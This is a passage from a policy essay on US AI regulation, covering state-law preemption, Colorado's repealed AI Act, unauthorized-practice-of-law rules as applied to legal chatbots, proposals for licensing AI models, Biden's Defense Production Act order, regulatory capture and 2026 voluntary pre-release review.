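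This objection is strong against the moratorium but weaker against the Cato brief. Congress decided in 1996 that platforms should mostly not be liable for users' posts, and California cannot reverse that decision just because it finds the result inadequate. Congress has made no comparable decision about AI systems that screen job applicants or price insurance. If it displaced state laws on those systems without writing its own, people would lose AI-specific protections and have to rely on older laws against discrimination and fraud.

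### Colorado and the cost of differing laws

Berry and colleagues call the burden of complying with many state laws "enormous" but give no figure. A well-known estimate for privacy laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. In 2022 it projected that if every state passed its own privacy law, those laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate does not cover AI laws, and even an accurate figure for them would have to be weighed against the harm they prevent.

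Colorado's AI Act might have supplied better evidence, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024, warning that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Legislators later postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they repealed it and passed a narrower replacement, which drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies more on telling people when AI has affected a decision about them.

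Critics of state regulation can fairly point out that businesses spent two years preparing for Colorado rules that never came into force. The governor who signed the law also shared the critics' concern, which helps their case. Supporters of state laws can reply that Colorado found and fixed the faults in its own statute before it took effect, whereas a mistake in a federal law would affect the whole country. That reply is less convincing because Colorado acted under outside pressure. Businesses had lobbied against the law, and the White House had singled it out five months before the repeal.

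Colorado's replacement law does not settle the dispute over differing state rules, because a company operating nationwide must still follow a Colorado rule that other states may not have. There is also no record of how much the original law would have cost or how many people it would have protected from discrimination.

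## Licensing, new agencies and reliance on existing law

Skorup's one confirmed argument about AI and licensing is about lawyers. On October 8, 2024, he presented "Welcoming Our AI Overlords and Improving Americans' Access to Justice", a paper he wrote with Boden. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the paper discusses how AI could make legal help accessible to litigants and the regulatory hurdles to this. The full paper does not seem to be publicly available. The summary includes no specific proposal for reform, so it is unclear whether Boden and Skorup would repeal the rules on the unauthorized practice of law, narrow them or exempt software. Andrea Simoncini, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence, was the panel's commenter. The society posted a video of the session, but there seems to be no written account of Simoncini's reply.

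### How the rules reach a chatbot

Suppose a debt collector sues a woman in New York over a credit card bill. The state lets her answer on a one-page form with checkboxes, but she doesn't know which ones to tick. A website may lawfully explain in general terms what each box means, but a volunteer without a law licence who hears her story and tells her which boxes apply commits a crime, because that is legal advice about her own case. In *Upsolve v. James*, a Cato brief that Skorup did not sign, Berry and Greenberg (2026) point out that the volunteer could lawfully advise her on managing the debt, but not on its legal implications.

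A chatbot that answers her question does the same job as the volunteer. Whether its developer is practising law is unsettled, and the answer could differ by state. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) describes this patchwork as a significant barrier to AI tools that help people with everyday legal problems. That judgment carries some weight because the organisation serves the courts and is not a technology company.

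The rules have already taken products off the market. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have its AI tell defendants in traffic court what to say through an earpiece. State bars warned its chief executive, Joshua Browder, that he could face criminal charges. He dropped the plan and said the company would also withdraw its divorce agreements and defamation demand letters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Rise of the Robot Lawyer*.

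DoNotPay is an awkward example for reformers because its product was overhyped. Engstrom and Engstrom (2023) accept this in *Don't Scapegoat Robots to Protect the Lawyer Monopoly on Services* but still argue for changing the rules. One company's exaggerations are a reason to punish exaggeration, but they have little bearing on whether a better tool should be legal.

### What a lawyer owes a client

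Defenders of the rules, such as Wendel (2025) in *The Case for the Traditionalists*, start from a lawyer's duties of loyalty, confidentiality and independence, and the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. A lawyer who breaks these duties can lose their licence, and a client who gets careless advice can sue for malpractice. A chatbot's developer does not automatically owe its users any of these duties, and may have commercial reasons to keep what they type.

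Accuracy is another concern. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Their licences did not prevent the mistake, but the judge could hold professionals responsible. A litigant who files the same brief without a lawyer bears the consequences herself and is less likely to notice the error. Colorado Lawyer's *Can Robot Lawyers Close the Access to Justice Gap?* (2024) treats inaccurate information for people without lawyers as one of the main risks of these tools.

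A lawsuit filed in March 2026 tests whether the rules against unauthorized practice of law cover a chatbot's developer. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI after Graciela Dela Torre, its opponent in an earlier dispute, replaced her lawyers with ChatGPT. Pathak (2026) argues that the rules exist to protect people like Dela Torre, who may give up rights because they trust an adviser with no training or accountability. But the insurer is seeking the damages, so the suit could establish a developer's liability without compensating the user for bad advice.

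Reformers answer that enforcement after the fact already covers the harm. *Scaling Justice* (Markovich 2025) relies on consumer protection and product liability law. DoNotPay's later history partly supports this. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused the company of never testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. But the case was about advertising and did not establish that a customer who loses in court because of a chatbot's mistake can recover damages.

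### Unmet need and Utah's complaints

Many Americans need cheaper legal help. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*, which takes the figure from a 2022 survey. The corporation distributes federal money to legal aid groups, which turn away about 1.8 million eligible applicants a year, or 49%. Only 29% of the people they help get full representation. Middle-income people struggle too. Federal appeals judge Bibas wrote in 2025 that even $200 an hour is too much for many people facing a divorce or an eviction, though a lawyer charging that rate may barely cover overheads.

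These figures measure need but do not show how much of it the licensing rules cause. The corporation blames a lack of money, and estimates that its grantees could serve every eligible applicant with $2.1 billion a year, against $979 million to keep services at their present level. A legislature could therefore reduce the gap by providing more money, without changing who may give legal advice. However, the corporation stands to gain from that funding, and its estimate covers only people poor enough to qualify.

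Utah provides some evidence on safety. Its "sandbox" lets approved businesses offer legal services in ways the state's rules would otherwise forbid. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* counted 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services up to January 2024. Nine involved a defined harm to a consumer, or about one in 8,400 services. Three audits of service quality found no substantial harm.

That is encouraging for reformers, but it is weak evidence about chatbots working alone. Lawyers still took part in most of the sandbox's delivery models, and their share rose from 72% to 79%. Complaints also leave out people who never learn that their advice was bad, and it is hard to say whether one in 8,400 is low without a comparable rate for ordinary law firms. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, was evaluating a Utah sandbox based largely on its own model. It also found that high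 entry costs may limit the scheme's effect.

Changing the rules may not make legal help much cheaper either. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology identifies two further bottlenecks, which are that law is adversarial and that it depends on human involvement. If the woman in New York can draft ten motions with a chatbot, the debt collector can draft ten replies, and a judge still has to read them all. Her checkbox form is a better use of AI, since it needs one correct answer and little argument.

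### The free speech challenge to lawyers' licences

Upsolve, a nonprofit that wants to train volunteers to help people with New York's debt form, has challenged the state's rules under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for New York held that the rules are subject only to intermediate scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. That test is easier to satisfy than the strict scrutiny that AB 2839 failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

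The trial court then upheld the rules, and Upsolve appealed again. Berry and Greenberg want the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny, because what the volunteer says determines whether a crime has occurred. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* for Upsolve raises a narrower question that may matter more to AI companies, which is whether New York must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. If it must, a general fear of bad advice would not be enough, and data like Utah's would become important. A chatbot company would still have to persuade a court that its model's answers deserve the same protection as a volunteer's.

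New York legislators are considering Senate Bill S7263, which would make AI companies liable for harm their chatbots cause while doing work that a human would need a professional licence to do. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in early 2026. Nicastro (2026), in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, objects that people might lose access to legal advice from chatbots. The bill is milder than a ban, because a company whose chatbot gives good advice would owe nothing under it. But a company that cannot predict its losses may block legal questions altogether, which would leave its users no better off than a ban would.

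### Licences for AI models

Skorup seems to have made no published statement on licences for AI models, a federal AI agency, regulatory capture by AI companies or the Defense Production Act. He and Thierer criticised favours to technology firms in a 2013 paper, but that was a decade before the debate over licensing AI.

That debate began in earnest in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create a new agency that would require companies to get a licence and demonstrate safety before developing AI on a significant scale. Blumenthal and Hawley then released a framework that called for an agency, licences and greater liability for developers, as Reason recounted. Congress did not enact it.

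Opponents doubted that the government needed another regulator. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* counted 15 cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 federal departments that could already deal with AI. The number of agencies does not show that any of them can judge whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) rejected licences as impractical and anti-competitive but called for standards on how companies build and operate AI, with a dedicated regulator to enforce them. Companies could release models without permission but would face penalties if they broke the standards. The standards would still be ex ante rules, though milder than licensing.

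### The Defense Production Act

President Biden chose a weaker measure than licensing. His October 2023 executive order required companies building especially large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industrial production for national defence.

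Ashley Mehra alone wrote the Mercatus Center's paper on this use of the Act, *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Mehra argues that Biden exceeded his powers because the Act is about securing physical goods in a crisis. Presidents have used it for military supplies in the Korean War, synthetic fuels in the 1970s and ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some members of Congress agreed with Mehra's view, and one objected at a U.S. House hearing that Congress had never authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

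Biden has a stronger case under the Act's text than this history suggests. Mehra acknowledges that one section lets the president demand information for studies of industry's capabilities. A government could reasonably say that it cannot assess AI's value to national defence without knowing what the largest models can do. The order's wider aims, such as preventing discrimination and worker displacement, are much harder to connect to national defence.

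In testimony published by the R Street Institute, Thierer told Congress that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That phrase fits a licence better than a reporting rule, since under the order a company could report its test results and release the model without waiting for approval. President Trump revoked the order early in his second term, so the courts may never decide whether Mehra was right.

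### How a licence could protect incumbents

The capture argument against licensing starts with fixed costs. If every licence required $20 million of tests, paperwork and legal work, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of that revenue on a licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

The established company also has more influence over what the licence requires. Regulators need technical advice, and the people who know most about large models usually work for the firms that build them. The standards may then describe what those firms already do, so a newcomer with a different method would have to change it or prove it is equally safe.

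Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* argues that licensing would keep some newcomers out of the market because investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a licence. With fewer rivals, the established firms would have even more influence when the regulator next revised its standards.

The economist George Stigler set out the general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), and Cato applies it to lawyers. Berry, Greenberg and Xenos (2026) cite Stigler in an earlier *Upsolve v. James* brief, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Berry and Greenberg argue that lawyers historically championed practice rules to limit competition. This history is better evidence than anything the critics of AI licensing have, because AI models, unlike lawyers, are not licensed.

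Legislators could weaken the first step by requiring licences only for the largest models, whose developers already spend far more than $20 million on training. That would exempt most start-ups, but not a challenger about to catch up with the leaders. It also wouldn't reduce the leaders' influence over the standards.

Firms can also capture a government that issues no licences. The White House delayed and softened its June 2026 order on AI, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* cites this as support for the view that technology executives hold "astonishing sway" over the administration. If so, the companies used that influence to get less regulation. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to distrust industry's advice on any AI policy, including reliance on existing law.

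### Harms too large for a lawsuit

The argument for reviewing a model before its release is that enforcing the law after harm occurs is not always enough. A court can order a company to pay for a lost traffic case, but it cannot undo the deaths from an engineered epidemic, and the company may not have enough money to compensate the survivors.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive to prevent harm when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion is about to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it little financial reason to spend more than that on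 safety, even if $100 million would remove the danger entirely.

Liability works much better for bad legal advice, where the loss is usually small enough for the company to pay and the victim knows whom to sue. A person could, without contradiction, oppose licences for legal chatbots and support them for the most dangerous models.

Criminal law has a similar weakness. The June 2026 order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against criminals who use AI to break into computers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Prosecutors can punish attackers they catch, but many attackers are abroad, and a conviction does not undo the damage.

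Prior review helps only if the tests can find the danger. A licence required at release would miss harm from a model that its developer uses internally, and it would not bind other countries. Skorup objected in 2023 that a pause would restrain only commercial AI while militaries continued. That objection would also apply to licences, but less strongly, because a review could stop a company from selling a dangerous model to the public even if an army kept a similar one.

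Kevin Frazier, who had shared the 2024 panel with Skorup, wrote for Cato in September 2026 about an industry body that would regulate AI developers much as FINRA regulates American stockbrokers. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. Shavell's problem is a market failure because the developer keeps the profit while other people bear most of the risk, so Frazier's test may leave room for some review of the most dangerous models.

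### Voluntary review in 2026

Federal policy now relies on cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Congressman Sam Liccardo recounted in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) that the White House suggested a vetting scheme that would have blocked unsafe models, then backed away from it. Under the order Trump signed on June 2, developers may give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

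The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and any binding rules would have to come from Congress, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) still describes the order as a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. Under the order, the government can learn about a dangerous model early but cannot stop a developer that refuses to take part or ignores its advice.

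Congress could close that gap without requiring licences. A statute could require outside testing of the largest models and let an agency block any release it judged too dangerous. A developer could release a model unless the agency objected, rather than having to wait for permission as it would under a licence.

Compulsory tests would still impose fixed costs, which an established company can afford more easily than a new rival. The agency would also probably need that company's engineers to advise it on what to test. Much of the capture argument would therefore apply to this law too. But the agency could stop a release that the threat of a lawsuit would not deter.
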